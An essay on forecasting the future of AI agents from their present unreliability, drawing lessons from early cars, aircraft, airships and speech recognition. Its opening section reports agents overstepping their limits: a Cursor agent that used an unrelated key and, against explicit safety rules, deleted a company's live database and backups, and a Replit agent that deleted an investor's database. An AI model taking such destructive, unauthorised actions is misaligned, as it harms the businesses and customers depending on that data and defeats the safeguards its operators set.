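# Forecasting the Future of AI Agents from Their Present Unreliability

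## What present failures can and cannot show

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and leaves the rest to its user, an agent can search files, write and run code, log in to other services and change what it finds there. The large AI companies had all introduced agents by the middle of 2025, but agents still fail often, in ways their users find hard to foresee. People tend to be too quick to predict from these failures what agents will be like in five or ten years.

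On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the customer data of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, it was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a block of cloud storage. The key that authorised the deletion came from an unrelated file. The storage turned out to hold PocketOS's live database, and Railway, its cloud provider, carried out the command without asking for confirmation. The backups were deleted too, because they were stored close to the main database. The deletion took nine seconds. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in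 9 seconds*, reported that PocketOS was down for more than 30 hours and that some rental firms could not find the records of people who had arrived to pick up a car. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, says that the company recovered all of the data.

### Two quick inferences

Episodes like this one invite two opposite conclusions. The pessimistic argument goes:

1. Agents fail often, and some of their failures are disastrous.
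2. Most work worth handing to an agent needs a system that seldom fails.
3. Therefore agents are a dead end.

The optimistic argument goes:

1. Agents fail often.
2. Early cars broke down often too, and cars became dependable and almost universal.
3. Therefore agents will become dependable and almost universal.

Neither the pessimist's conclusion nor the optimist's follows. The pessimist's premises describe agents as they are now, so a conclusion about the future also requires assuming that the failure rate will not fall far enough. The optimist has to assume that it will. Neither side states its assumption, even though it is the one claim the other side would dispute.

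People make both arguments in practice. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to an investor, Jason Lemkin. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that apps built with such tools were not yet ready for many commercial uses, and added, "They will get there." He gave no support for this prediction, which is the premise missing from the optimist's argument. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus does try to support the pessimist's missing premise. In *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, Marcus (2025) argues that the failures are built into language models, the technology on which present agents run. His criticism is aimed at language models, however, and he expects agents built in some other way to become one of the great time-savers in history.

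The PocketOS deletion does little to support either side. It shows that a failure of this kind can happen even with a leading model and explicit safety rules in the project's settings, both of which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says were in place. It does not show how often such failures happen, which would require knowing how many times agents hit a similar problem and did something sensible. People also disagree about the cause. Crane blamed an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards, while Boran (2026), in *Vibe coding killed PocketOS's database, not the AI*, blamed people. When Crane asked Cursor for an explanation, it produced a confession: "I guessed instead of verifying." But a language model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation so far, so the confession is weak evidence about what went wrong.

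### Capability, success rate and reliability

Part of the confusion comes from using the word "works" for several properties. A task is within an agent's *capability* if the agent completes it on some attempts under good conditions. The agent's *success rate* is the share of its attempts at a set of tasks that end in a correct result. Its *reliability* is how consistently and predictably it performs, and how limited the harm is when it fails.

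Two agents with the same success rate can differ a great deal in reliability. Suppose each tries ten tasks ten times and gets 90 of the 100 attempts right. One agent fails the same task all ten times. The other fails each task once, on an attempt nobody can predict. A user can learn to keep the hard task away from the first agent and trust it with the other nine, but has to check everything the second agent does.

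In *New Paper*, a post introducing their research on agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan borrow their account of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety. They divide it into consistency (getting the same result on the same task), robustness (holding up under imperfect conditions), calibration (signalling doubt when it is warranted) and safety (keeping mistakes repairable). A success rate leaves most of this out. It would count the PocketOS deletion as one failure, the same as a coding task that ended with a misnamed variable.

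Their work also shows how the same measurements can lead to very different forecasts, depending on an unstated assumption about how the failure rate will fall. They tested agents built on 14 models, released over 18 months, and found that reliability had improved only modestly while success rates rose substantially. If the reliability trend continued in a straight line, they point out, agents would reach 100% in about three years. But they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%, and so on, in which case agents would never reach 100%.

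### Three forecasts that people run together

"Agents will succeed" can mean that agents will be able to do a task, that they will do it dependably, or that people will adopt them. Marcus quotes predictions from around the start of 2025 that illustrate all three. On capability, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI in 2025 to be able to do what a PhD student or an early-career professional can do. On adoption, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and change how much companies produce. On reliability, Marcus himself predicted that agents would remain "far from reliable" outside very narrow uses. Amodei and Marcus disagreed in spirit, but both predictions could have been right, because an agent may be able to do a task without doing it dependably.

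Capability, dependability and adoption also need different evidence. A few well-documented successes can show that an agent is able to do a task, but showing that it does the task dependably takes many repeated attempts, with varied instructions and some deliberately introduced faults. Adoption depends on dependability but also on price, law, habit and the alternatives, so a dependable technology can still find few buyers. People can also adopt agents before anyone has shown that they are dependable enough for the work, as PocketOS and Lemkin did. Rising use of agents is therefore poor evidence that they have become dependable, and slow uptake is poor evidence that they cannot do the work. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that unreliability is one reason why agents have changed the economy only gradually while their benchmark scores climbed, though they say it is not the only one.

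Forecasts about agents also depend on the time frame. In a January 2025 post, Marcus predicted that agents would eventually be worth trillions of dollars and do a huge fraction of all knowledge work, but that this would probably not happen within the decade, except in narrow uses. Someone could quote half of that post to support either quick inference.

### Why a list of successes proves little

The optimist can add more cases to the cars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017), in an essay on how people mispredict AI, gives a list of technologies that promised much, disappointed, and later did more than anyone had hoped. The best case on it is GPS. The United States began launching the satellites in 1978 so that its forces could place bombs precisely. The system's first operational use for that purpose came in 1991, the programme nearly died several times, and the American military did not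 generally accept its usefulness until the early 2000s. Now it times electrical grids and steers delivery trucks. Brooks also lists solar power, wind power, the sequencing of individual genomes and computing itself. (Brooks does not claim that every technology follows this path, only that AI probably will, and more slowly than enthusiasts think.)

A list of technologies that began badly and later became dependable, however long, is not enough to estimate the odds that an unreliable technology will improve, because it leaves out the failures. Suppose that 100 technologies all failed often in their early years, that 20 of them became dependable, and that their makers abandoned the other 80. A writer could fill several pages with the 20 successes, but the chance that a technology with a bad start becomes dependable would still be only 20%.

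The same point in terms of odds, using Bayes' rule:

odds of success given early failures = odds of success beforehand × (share of eventual successes that failed early ÷ share of eventual flops that failed early)

In the example both shares are 100%, so the ratio is one and the odds stay at one to four. Early failure then supports neither pessimism nor optimism, since a symptom that nearly every new technology shows cannot distinguish the ones that will eventually fail. In reality the ratio is probably somewhat below one, because a few technologies work well from the start and presumably do better than average. But early failure would be strong evidence only if the two shares were far apart.

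Successful technologies are easy to list because people still use them and write their histories, while few people write about abandoned ones. Writers also choose examples that fit their expectations. Someone who already expects agents to succeed will think of GPS, but someone who expects them to fail could list failed technologies about as easily.

Stories of failure are filtered too. In October 2026, reports circulated that a rogue AI agent had deleted the edited footage of a Swedish reality series. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that the broadcaster, TV4, denied it. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, reported that TV4 attributed the loss to human error and a failed backup, and had to re-edit the whole season and postpone the premiere to 2027. The story was believable because agents really had deleted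 things. But nobody writes an article when an agent encounters a faulty credential and asks its user what to do.

### Structured analogies

Historical comparison is still useful if the forecaster does it with some discipline. The best-tested procedure is probably "structured analogies", which Green and Armstrong (2007) proposed in *Structured analogies for forecasting*. They worried that people think of one case that suits them and then stop looking. In a longer working version under the same title, Green and Armstrong (2004) give the example of an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. The US Environmental Protection Agency approved it based on a single comparison, with the port of Milford Haven in Wales. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground near it and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

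The procedure has five steps. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation, listing possible outcomes where feasible, and then recruits experts, preferably five or more. Each expert describes as many similar past cases as possible, without yet considering how similar they are. The expert then lists how each case resembles and differs from the situation, scores its similarity from 0 to 10, and notes which possible outcome it suggests. Finally, the administrator, not the expert, derives the forecast by a rule, such as taking the outcome of the highest-scoring case.

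Green and Armstrong tested this on eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover bid, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts that had already taken place, excluded the answers of experts who recognised one, and offered three to six possible outcomes for each. Some experts used the procedure and others just gave their judgement.

| Basis of the forecast | Correct | Number of forecasts |
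|---|---|---|
| Chance | 28% | – |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% | 106 |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% | 97 |
| Experts who recalled one case only | 38% | 53 |
| Experts who recalled two or more cases | 56% | 44 |
| Two or more cases, with direct experience of the closest | 60% | 23 |

Unaided experts barely beat chance. Experts using the procedure did better in seven of the eight conflicts (the nurses' dispute was the exception), and much of the gain came from those who could think of more than one case. Long experience in managing conflicts did not help, and neither did discussing the problem with colleagues. The mechanical rule also improved accuracy. In 22 instances, an expert's forecast went against the expert's own cases, and 25% of those forecasts were right. When the rule was applied to the same experts' cases, 45% of its forecasts were right.

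These figures are encouraging, but the study covered only eight conflicts, and the 60% rests on 23 forecasts. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random, so those who recalled several cases may have been more careful people. Unlike technologies, conflicts also tend to end within months or a few years, in one of a few recognisable ways. The procedure only partly corrects the bias towards famous successes, because experts can list only the cases they remember.

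Asking about the failures directly does help. Green and Armstrong retell a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who worked with a team designing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that a proposal would take them between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman asked the most experienced of them to think of comparable teams. The man said that about 40% had eventually given up and none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The project took eight years. The man had known about the other teams all along but had not used that knowledge when the team made its estimate.

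### Five questions for every comparison case

A forecast about agents can likewise compare several past technologies, including ones that failed, by asking the same questions about each. The useful questions are about features that might distinguish the technologies that eventually succeeded from those that didn't, since early failure was common to both.

1. **How often did it fail?** This means failures counted against attempts, or against hours or miles of use. Anecdotes supply only the failures.

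2. **Was the failure rate already falling?** A technology that fails one time in five and failed one time in two a few years earlier is a different prospect from one that has stayed at one in five for a decade. The comparison has to use tasks of similar difficulty, or a change in what people attempt will look like a change in the machine.

3. **Could people diagnose the causes?** Engineers can remove a fault once they have found it. Part of the PocketOS failure was of this sort: as Tom's Hardware (2026) reported, Railway soon changed its system so that the same command no longer deletes data at once and beyond recall. Why the agent ignored its instructions is harder to establish, and Railway's change does nothing about that.

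4. **Who bore the cost of a failure, and could they work around it?** Users put up with a great deal when the damage is small, falls on themselves and is easy to repair. At PocketOS much of it fell on car rental firms that had no say in the use of the agent, and Crane's company set about rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. An assistant whose output someone reviews can fail far more often and still be worth having.

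5. **What was the rival?** Nobody compares a new technology with perfection. They compare it with what they would otherwise use, which for a coding agent may be a human programmer, who also makes mistakes and costs more, or an ordinary script that does less but does it the same way every time. The rival can improve too, and a technology whose failure rate falls every year may still lose to it.

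## Cars and aircraft: frequent failure followed by adoption

Optimists usually cite cars, whose early breakdowns are well documented. Between 1895 and 1911, newspapers and motoring clubs held long public runs and counted how many cars finished.

### Starters and finishers

America's first motor race took place in Chicago on Thanksgiving Day 1895, over 54 miles of road covered in fresh snow. According to the Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Chicago Times-Herald Race of 1895* (2005), almost 80 entrants had promised to come, 11 agreed to run in such weather, six reached the start and two finished. The winner averaged 7 miles per hour. The Motocycle's *The Times-Herald Race*, a trade paper's report from that month, says that one car smashed a wheel dodging a streetcar on its way to the start and that part of another's steering gear snapped. It also describes a petrol car whose wheels spun in the snow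 until its driver decided not to race, and an electric car that left the course after the snow overworked its battery. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a newspaper account of attendants tying one of the winning car's tyres back on with ropes.

The British Thousand Miles Trial of 1900 is more informative, since it was much longer and had ten times as many starters. Its organisers wanted to test the cars and also to show them to a sceptical public, many of whom had never seen one (Collins, 2025, *The Thousand Mile Trial*). Grace's Guide's *1900 One Thousand Mile Trial* lists 83 entries and 65 starters, of which 51 were still running at Edinburgh and 35 (54% of starters) made it back to London. Motor Sport's *Veteran to Classic* counts only 12 drivers (18%) as successful, presumably by a stricter standard.

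Even the 54% makes the cars sound worse than they were for ordinary use. The route was about 1,060 miles long. If cars dropped out at a constant rate per mile, the chance of getting through any given 100 miles was

0.54^(100/1,060) ≈ 0.94

and for a ten-mile errand the same arithmetic gives better than 99%. (The rate was not quite constant. Edinburgh was a little short of halfway, and 22% of the starters dropped out before it, against 31% of the remaining cars after it, so the cars were probably wearing out.) A machine that could barely manage a tour of Britain might be perfectly adequate for visiting patients or fetching someone from the station.

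A car could also break down and still finish the trial. Frank Hedges Butler finished, but his account in *1900 One Thousand Mile Trial* lists several punctures, piston rings that worked round and lost compression, a valve part that put one cylinder out of action, and burners that blew out on hills. He got up at five every morning to get the car ready.

It is harder than one would expect to tell from the trials whether cars were improving. *Early Automobile Races and Trials* (Freeston, 1906) gives figures for several later events, and the last column below shows the result of the same calculation for each.

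| Event | Miles | Started | Finished | Share finishing | Implied chance of lasting 100 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 1895 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 33% | 13% |
| Thousand Miles Trial, 1900 | 1,060 | 65 | 35 | 54% | 94% |
| Paris–Vienna, 1902 | 615 | 137 | 80 | 58% | 92% |
| Glasgow–London, 1904 | about 400 | 30 | 26 | 87% | 96% |
| Light cars at Hereford, 1904 | 620 | 35 | 23 | 66% | 93% |

These figures don't reliably show that cars improved enormously between 1895 and 1900, or that they hardly improved afterwards. The Chicago figure comes from only six cars, driven through snowdrifts. Later drivers also used much of the improvement to go faster, which made the later tests harder. The drivers of 1900 kept to a legal limit of 12 miles per hour, while the fastest heavy car to Vienna averaged 38.7.

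Results in the Glidden tours, American reliability runs that began in 1905, also depended on how strict the rules were. The VMCCA, a club for owners of old cars, notes that the scoring in 1905 let many contestants finish with a perfect score. By 1909 the organisers had tightened the rules. According to an article from that year, described by the racing history site First Super Speedway, the new rules put observers on board and would end "cars being rebuilt, and no record made of their troubles". According to Scientific American's *Results of the Glidden Tour*, none of the 27 contestants in 1910 escaped a penalty, while 14 of 64 did in 1911, on a gentler tour without the previous year's rigid technical examination. A forecaster who looked only at perfect scores from 1905 to 1910 would have mistaken the effect of stricter rules for a decline in the reliability of American cars.

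### Removing the faults

The history of individual faults shows the improvement more clearly than finishing rates do. Tyres punctured constantly, so makers introduced detachable rims and spare wheels, which made repairs quicker, and later stronger tyres, which punctured less. Butler's burners heated the tubes that ignited the fuel in many early engines, and wind or a steep hill could put them out. Magnetos, which make a spark from the engine's motion, removed the need for a flame. Starting a petrol engine meant turning a heavy crank that could kick back and injure the person holding it. In 1912 Cadillac began selling cars with Charles Kettering's electric starter. *Car Wars* (Rhodes, 2014) quotes a museum curator who thinks this removed the last big obstacle to driving a petrol car.

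Makers learned from each other's products too. In 1905 Henry Ford took apart a component of a crashed French car to find out why it was so light and strong, and found that it was made of vanadium steel. Foreman-Peck recounts in *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car* that Ford then had to bring over an Englishman who knew how to make the steel commercially. In 1908 Cadillac's British agent let officials choose three new cars from stock, dismantle them and mix up the parts. According to Motor Sport, two mechanics rebuilt all three, using forty new pieces in one of them, and the cars started easily and ran round the Brooklands track. An owner could now hope to replace a broken part without paying someone to make a new one by hand.

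People could easily recognize these faults, such as punctures, trace each one to a part and change that part in every later car. But when an agent gives a wrong answer that looks right, its user may not know that anything needs fixing.

### Why people bought them anyway

The Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997) gives 8,000 registered motor vehicles in the United States in 1900, 468,500 in 1910 and 9,239,161 in 1920. The early figures rely heavily on estimates, but the rapid growth is not in doubt. Hundreds of thousands of people bought cars well before they were dependable by modern standards.

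People adopted cars despite frequent breakdowns largely because early owners could tolerate them. In 1900 most cars belonged to rich men who bought them for touring. They had time to spare and often employed a chauffeur who was also a mechanic, so a breakdown meant a lost afternoon and some embarrassment. Many repairs needed only hand tools, and a blacksmith or bicycle shop could do some of the others. If the car still wouldn't run, a horse could tow it home.

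Cars competed with horses, which went lame, fell ill, tired after a moderate distance and had to be fed whether or not they worked. Foreman-Peck reproduces British estimates from 1900 in which a small petrol car cost about 9% more than a horse for someone travelling 3,000 miles a year, but roughly half as much for someone travelling 6,000. The estimates include depreciation but not the driver's wages, and they come from a motoring engineer, who may have been generous to cars. Still, they suggest that cars were already cheaper for heavy users at a time when nearly half the cars in a well-publicised trial failed to finish.

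### The cars that lost

Petrol cars competed with steam and electric cars, and both outnumbered them in the US census for 1900, which counted 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 petrol cars. The historian David Kirsch told Rhodes that leading engineers of the day would have expected electric cars to be everywhere as soon as someone produced a better battery, with petrol cars limited to perhaps 2% of the market.

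The Electric Vehicle Company made the most ambitious bet on electricity. It grew out of a New York cab service and planned to put 12,000 electric cabs on the streets of American cities. Rae, in *The Electric Vehicle Company*, puts the number built at about 2,000, while Kirsch and Mom (2002), in *Visions of Transportation*, give a figure of about 850 in service around the beginning of 1901. The company was in financial trouble by 1900 and defaulted in 1907.

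Its cabs had faults. A former executive remembered tyres that lasted two or three hundred miles. The batteries were extremely heavy, suffered from vibration and wore out quickly. Everyone in the business knew that the battery was the problem, and Thomas Edison announced in 1901 that he was close to solving it. His battery reached the market properly in 1909. It was better than the old lead ones but more expensive, and it fell far short of expectations. Kirsch thinks that the announcement itself did harm, because people who might have bought an electric car put off the purchase or bought a petrol car instead. The third of the five questions, whether people could diagnose the causes, should therefore be supplemented by asking whether anyone had a remedy. People had one for the ignition burner, but they only hoped for one for the battery.

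Historians disagree about how much the technology contributed to the company's failure. Rae considers it an avoidable error of judgement. He points out that Edison had told an interviewer in 1897 that horseless carriages would most likely run on petrol or naphtha unless someone invented a better battery. Kirsch and Mom argue that the company also failed because it sold rides, as a tramway does, when the public turned out to want its own vehicles. They note that petrol cab firms did badly too. So many failed in Paris and Berlin because of unreliable service that people spoke of a taxicab crisis. Meanwhile, urban delivery firms, which cared more about economy and reliability than range, kept buying electric trucks, and many still ran them in the 1920s. This is hard to reconcile with Foreman-Peck's verdict that electric vehicles were simply more expensive and less reliable. Both views are probably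 right, but about different jobs. A cab or touring car needs a much better battery than a van that drives a short fixed round and returns to its depot every night.

Steam cars lost out to petrol cars even though they did not break down much more often. In the British Automobile Club's 650-mile reliability trial of 1902, steam cars made by the American firm Locomobile were the only vehicles in the £150–200 class to complete the course. Across the £150–300 range, steam cars scored 3.5% fewer marks than petrol cars. But they averaged 18 miles to the gallon against 35.5 for petrol cars, and in an American trial the same year most of them used between 80 and 115 gallons of water per 100 miles. Steam engines wasted fuel because they burned petrol to boil water and then ran on the steam. This mattered little while cars were short-lived novelties and American petrol was cheap. Once cars became dependable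 enough to cover long distances, fuel made up more of the total cost, so the petrol engine's improving reliability helped it displace steam. By 1904 American makers were producing 21,692 cars a year, all but 300 of them with petrol engines.

Some economists think that the outcome was partly luck, and that an early lead for steam or electricity could have become permanent as fuel stations, mechanics and buyers' habits adapted to it. Foreman-Peck replies that petrol won separately in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. If steam had had an even chance in each country, the chance of its losing in all four would have been 0.5⁴, or about 6%. This calculation treats the four countries as independent, but American makers copied European cars, as Ford's experience with French steel shows. Foreman-Peck has better evidence in the timing. The American market abandoned steam before mass production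 had given petrol cars any advantage of scale, and when Locomobile was building more cars than any petrol manufacturer.

### Breakdowns and deaths

Breakdowns and accidents measure different things, though discussions of early cars often conflate them. The official series on road deaths shows a quite different pattern from the reliability trials. The figures below come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026).

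| Year | Registered vehicles | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1904 | 55,290 | 172 | 22.93 |
| 1909 | 312,000 | 1,174 | 45.33 |
| 1921 | 10.5 million | 13,253 | 24.08 |
| 1950 | 49.2 million | 33,186 | 7.24 |
| 1966 | 93.9 million | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 2000 | 221.5 million | 41,945 | 1.53 |
| 2024 | 297.5 million | 39,254 | 1.19 |

The death rate doubled between 1904 and 1909, while registrations grew more than fivefold and makers fixed one mechanical fault after another. Failing to start was not a deadly fault, and better cars went faster, in greater numbers, among pedestrians and horses that were not used to them. The later fall in the death rate owes much to things other than the car's dependability, such as road design, driving tests, seat belts, drink-driving laws and emergency medicine.

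The fall was also slow, so someone who waited for cars to become safe before buying one would have waited for most of the twentieth century. From 1921 to 2024 the rate dropped by a factor of twenty, halving about every 24 years on average, though it rose in the early 1960s and again in 2020 and 2021. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) estimates 1.10 for 2025, and Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, reports 1.02 for the first half of 2026.

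Intuition about safety can mislead even specialists. Richard Meade, who ran a New York cab company, wrote that every accident insurer he had asked thought petrol cabs, being faster, were more dangerous than electric ones. But his accident claims fell as he retired the electric cabs. In a memo quoted by Kirsch and Mom, he described the electric cabs as heavier, harder to control and prone to skidding on their solid tyres.

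The two measures are much closer for aircraft than for cars, because a pilot whose engine stops cannot pull over. Charles Rolls, whose Panhard was among the fastest cars in the Thousand Miles Trial, died in 1910 when the tail of his Wright aeroplane broke at a flying display.

### The editorial of October 1903

On 7 October 1903 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, tried to launch a piloted aeroplane from a houseboat on the Potomac. He had $50,000 from the War Department and a distinguished scientific reputation. The machine fell into the river. Two days later, in an editorial titled "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly", the New York Times reasoned from the time evolution would need to give a bird working wings that mathematicians and engineers might produce a real flying machine "in from one million to ten million years". Langley failed again on 8 December. On 17 December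 Wilbur and Orville Wright made four powered flights in North Carolina, the longest lasting 59 seconds.

The editorial's mistake was to treat one team's failure with one machine as evidence about what any team could do. Langley had put most of his effort into a light, powerful engine and had given his pilot little means of controlling the aircraft and no practice in flying it. The Wrights had treated control as the main problem. When they found in 1901 that their gliders produced less lift than the published tables predicted, they tested about 200 small wing shapes in a homemade wind tunnel. In 1902 they made hundreds of glides in a redesigned glider, some of them over 600 feet.

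Wilbur Wright described the 1902 glides to a society of engineers in Chicago in June 1903, and the society printed his lecture that summer. A reader could not have known from it that the Wrights would succeed in December, but would have known that they were making hundreds of controlled flights and getting better at it. The editorial writer could therefore have learned from a published source that someone's failure rate was falling.

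The first successful flights had little value as transport. A gust wrecked the Wrights' machine on the day it first flew. They made about a hundred flights in 1904, most of them very short, and one of 24 miles in October 1905. If the newspaper had predicted that aeroplanes would remain useless for several more years, it would have been right.

### Mail pilots and airlines

The US Post Office began flying mail in May 1918. On the first day, the pilot leaving Washington for Philadelphia flew the wrong way and came down in Maryland. The service had few pilots, and more than thirty of them died before private contractors took over the last routes in 1927.

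The airmail service survived partly because the mail could often continue by train after a forced landing, although the pilots had no such fallback. Speed was the aeroplane's only advantage over the train. In February 1921, with Congress doubtful about paying for the service, the Post Office sent four aircraft to carry mail across the continent, two from each coast, flying through the night. One pilot died in Nevada, and bad weather stopped both westbound flights. The mail from the fourth aircraft, passed from pilot to pilot, crossed the country in about 33 hours, roughly three days faster than by rail. Congress funded the service despite the death and the three failed flights because the fourth had shown that aircraft could carry mail faster than any train.

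The service then worked to reduce pilot deaths. Many of its aircraft were war-surplus DH-4s, in which the pilot originally sat between the engine and a large fuel tank and could be crushed in a crash. A rebuilt version moved the pilot behind the tank. The service won aviation's Collier Trophy for 1922 for flying a year without a fatal accident. From 1923, the Post Office put up lines of beacons so that pilots could follow a route at night.

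Airline travel kept getting safer long after it became common. In *Airline safety*, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk fell nearly fortyfold in about fifty years, halving roughly once a decade, which is much faster than on American roads. Airlines have professional crews, compulsory accident investigation and a small number of aircraft types, so they can apply the lessons of one crash to every similar aircraft within weeks.

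### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, shows how well this process can work and how it can go wrong at first. It entered service with the British airline BOAC in May 1952. A year later one broke up in a storm near Calcutta, and investigators blamed the weather. On 10 January 1954 another broke up in clear air near Elba, killing all 35 people on board, and BOAC grounded its Comets.

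Engineers did not know the cause, so they first tried to fix everything they could think of. They suspected a fire or a disintegrating engine, among other things, and made about fifty modifications. The Comets returned to service on 23 March. On 8 April one broke up near Naples, killing 21 people, and within days the government withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness.

The Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, under Arnold Hall, pursued several lines of investigation. The navy searched the seabed off Elba with underwater cameras and raised most of the aircraft. An Italian pathologist had found ruptured lungs in the victims, which suggested that the cabin had burst. That made metal fatigue a possible cause, because fatigue cracks grow a little each time a part takes a load, and every flight pressurized and depressurized the cabin.

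To test the idea, Hall's team put a whole Comet fuselage into a water tank with the wings sticking out. They filled the cabin with water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure while jacks flexed the wings. Because water hardly compresses, a cabin that split would tear instead of exploding, and the place where the crack began would be preserved. The aircraft had already made about 1,200 real flights. After about 1,800 simulated ones, the cabin split at the corner of a window, where the measured stress was well above what de Havilland had calculated. In August a fishing boat brought up a piece of the Elba aircraft's roof, and it too had a fatigue crack at the corner of an opening.

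De Havilland had run an honest fatigue test on a cabin section before the accidents, but the result was badly misleading. The section lasted for more than 15,000 cycles because engineers had previously inflated it to about twice the normal pressure to test its strength. This had stretched the metal slightly at the most stressed points and made the section more resistant to fatigue than the cabins that passengers flew in.

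De Havilland redesigned the windows and thickened the skin, and the Comet 4 began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in October 1958. Other manufacturers learned from the published findings. The Comet is a nearly perfect example of a failure being diagnosed and removed. Engineers call this process reliability growth when it is repeated over many faults. But the redesigned Comet came too late commercially. Boeing's larger 707 started on the same route three weeks later, and American jets took most of the market.

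### Airships

Passenger airships, by contrast, performed well and were then abandoned. The German *Graf Zeppelin* made 590 flights between 1928 and 1937, covered more than a million miles and never injured a passenger, a record no airline of the period matched.

Other airships did much worse. The British R101 left for India in October 1930 after only one trial flight since its builders had lengthened it. It crashed in France in bad weather, and the crash and fire killed 48 of the 54 people on board. Britain then scrapped its sister ship, the R100, which had flown to Canada and back that summer. On 6 May 1937 the *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing in New Jersey. The disaster killed 35 of the 97 people on board and a man on the ground, and commercial airship travel ended almost at once.

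Helium would have prevented the fires. The United States controlled nearly all of the supply and, after Germany annexed Austria in 1938, refused to sell any to Germany. But helium did not protect airships from the weather. The US Navy lost the helium-filled *Shenandoah*, *Akron* and *Macon* in bad weather between 1925 and 1935, and 73 men died on the *Akron* alone. An airship had to be both enormous and light to fly, which made its structure vulnerable to strong winds.

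Airships were also at a disadvantage because so few were built. The world produced a few dozen large ones at most between the wars, each a major national project, so every loss destroyed a large part of the fleet and designers learned comparatively little from it. Aeroplane makers built thousands of machines and could learn from repeated crashes. By 1939 Pan American was carrying passengers across the Atlantic by flying boat in about a day, when the *Hindenburg* had needed two or three.

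### What an observer could have known

In these cases, how often a technology failed was a poor guide to whether it would be adopted. Steam cars did almost as well as petrol cars in the 1902 trial, but two years later most American factories had stopped making them. Aeroplanes replaced airships even though the *Graf Zeppelin* had a spotless passenger safety record and the mail planes had a dreadful safety record.

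The direction of change was more useful, where someone had measured it. In the long French road races, the average speed of the finishers rose from 11.8 miles per hour in 1895 to 30.8 in early 1900, and only two steam cars completed their courses in that period. Foreman-Peck emphasises these results because they were public. He may give them too much weight, since speed is not dependability and the averages cover only the cars that finished. But together with the published fuel and running costs, they gave an attentive buyer in 1902 decent grounds for preferring petrol to steam. The Wrights' glides provided similar evidence for the aeroplane.

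Asking what a technology still needed, and whether anyone had it, also helped. In 1897 Edison said that petrol would probably win unless someone invented a better battery, which was a good forecast because it named the condition. Four years later he persuaded himself and many others that he was about to invent one. An observer in 1901 could see that electric cars depended on an invention that did not yet exist, while petrol cars depended on improvements that makers were already selling. Airships in 1936 needed helium from a foreign government and a way of surviving storms.

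Other things are clear only in retrospect. In 1900 nobody could have known how quickly America would pave its country roads, or that Ford would get the price of a usable car down to $600 by 1912. If either had gone differently, the electric car's short range would have mattered less. Kirsch, quoted in Down To Earth's *Distant dream*, thinks electric vehicles might have kept the urban service market if their makers had organised in 1900 instead of 1910. That is possible, and no breakdown statistic from 1900 could have settled it. An observer in 1910 could not have foreseen the First World War, when governments bought thousands of aeroplanes and trained pilots. A careful forecaster could have ranked petrol above steam and perhaps, by the mid-1930s, aeroplanes above airships, but would have been guessing about the dates.

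## Speech recognition: error rates that fell, stalled and fell again

Researchers have scored speech recognition programs, which convert speech into text, on recorded telephone conversations since the early 1990s. For several years in the middle of that period, progress seemed to stop. The scores come close to a long, consistent record of error rates, which nobody kept for breakdowns in early cars. Speech recognition programs also resemble AI agents more than cars do, because they are software that learns from examples, and engineers can seldom trace their mistakes to a single part.

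### Counting wrong words

The standard measure is the word error rate. A scorer lines up the program's transcript with a correct one, the reference, and counts the words that are wrong, missing or added. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran many of the field's tests, and NIST's *ASR Metrics* gives the formula:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the reference

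Suppose someone says "please do not delete the old files" and the program writes "please do delete the the cold files". It has dropped "not", added a "the" and put "cold" for "old", so the word error rate is 3/7, or 43%. The formula weights the three mistakes equally, although the missing "not" is by far the worst. Added words also count as errors, so the rate can exceed 100%.

Low error rates sound better than they are in use. If errors strike words independently, the chance that a 20-word sentence comes out clean is (1 − error rate)^20:

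- at 20%, 0.80^20 ≈ 1%
- at 5%, 0.95^20 ≈ 36%
- at 1%, 0.99^20 ≈ 82%

Real errors cluster in noisy or mumbled stretches, so somewhat more sentences come out clean than this, and the bad ones are worse.

### Pierce's letter and the statistical methods

In 1969 John Pierce, a research director at Bell Telephone Laboratories, more or less told speech recognition researchers to give up in a published letter. He thought they worked on the problem because it was glamorous and brought in money, and he compared most of them to "mad inventors" and "untrustworthy engineers". Programs of the time could recognize about 95% of words with a small vocabulary and few speakers, but Pierce saw no economic use for that.

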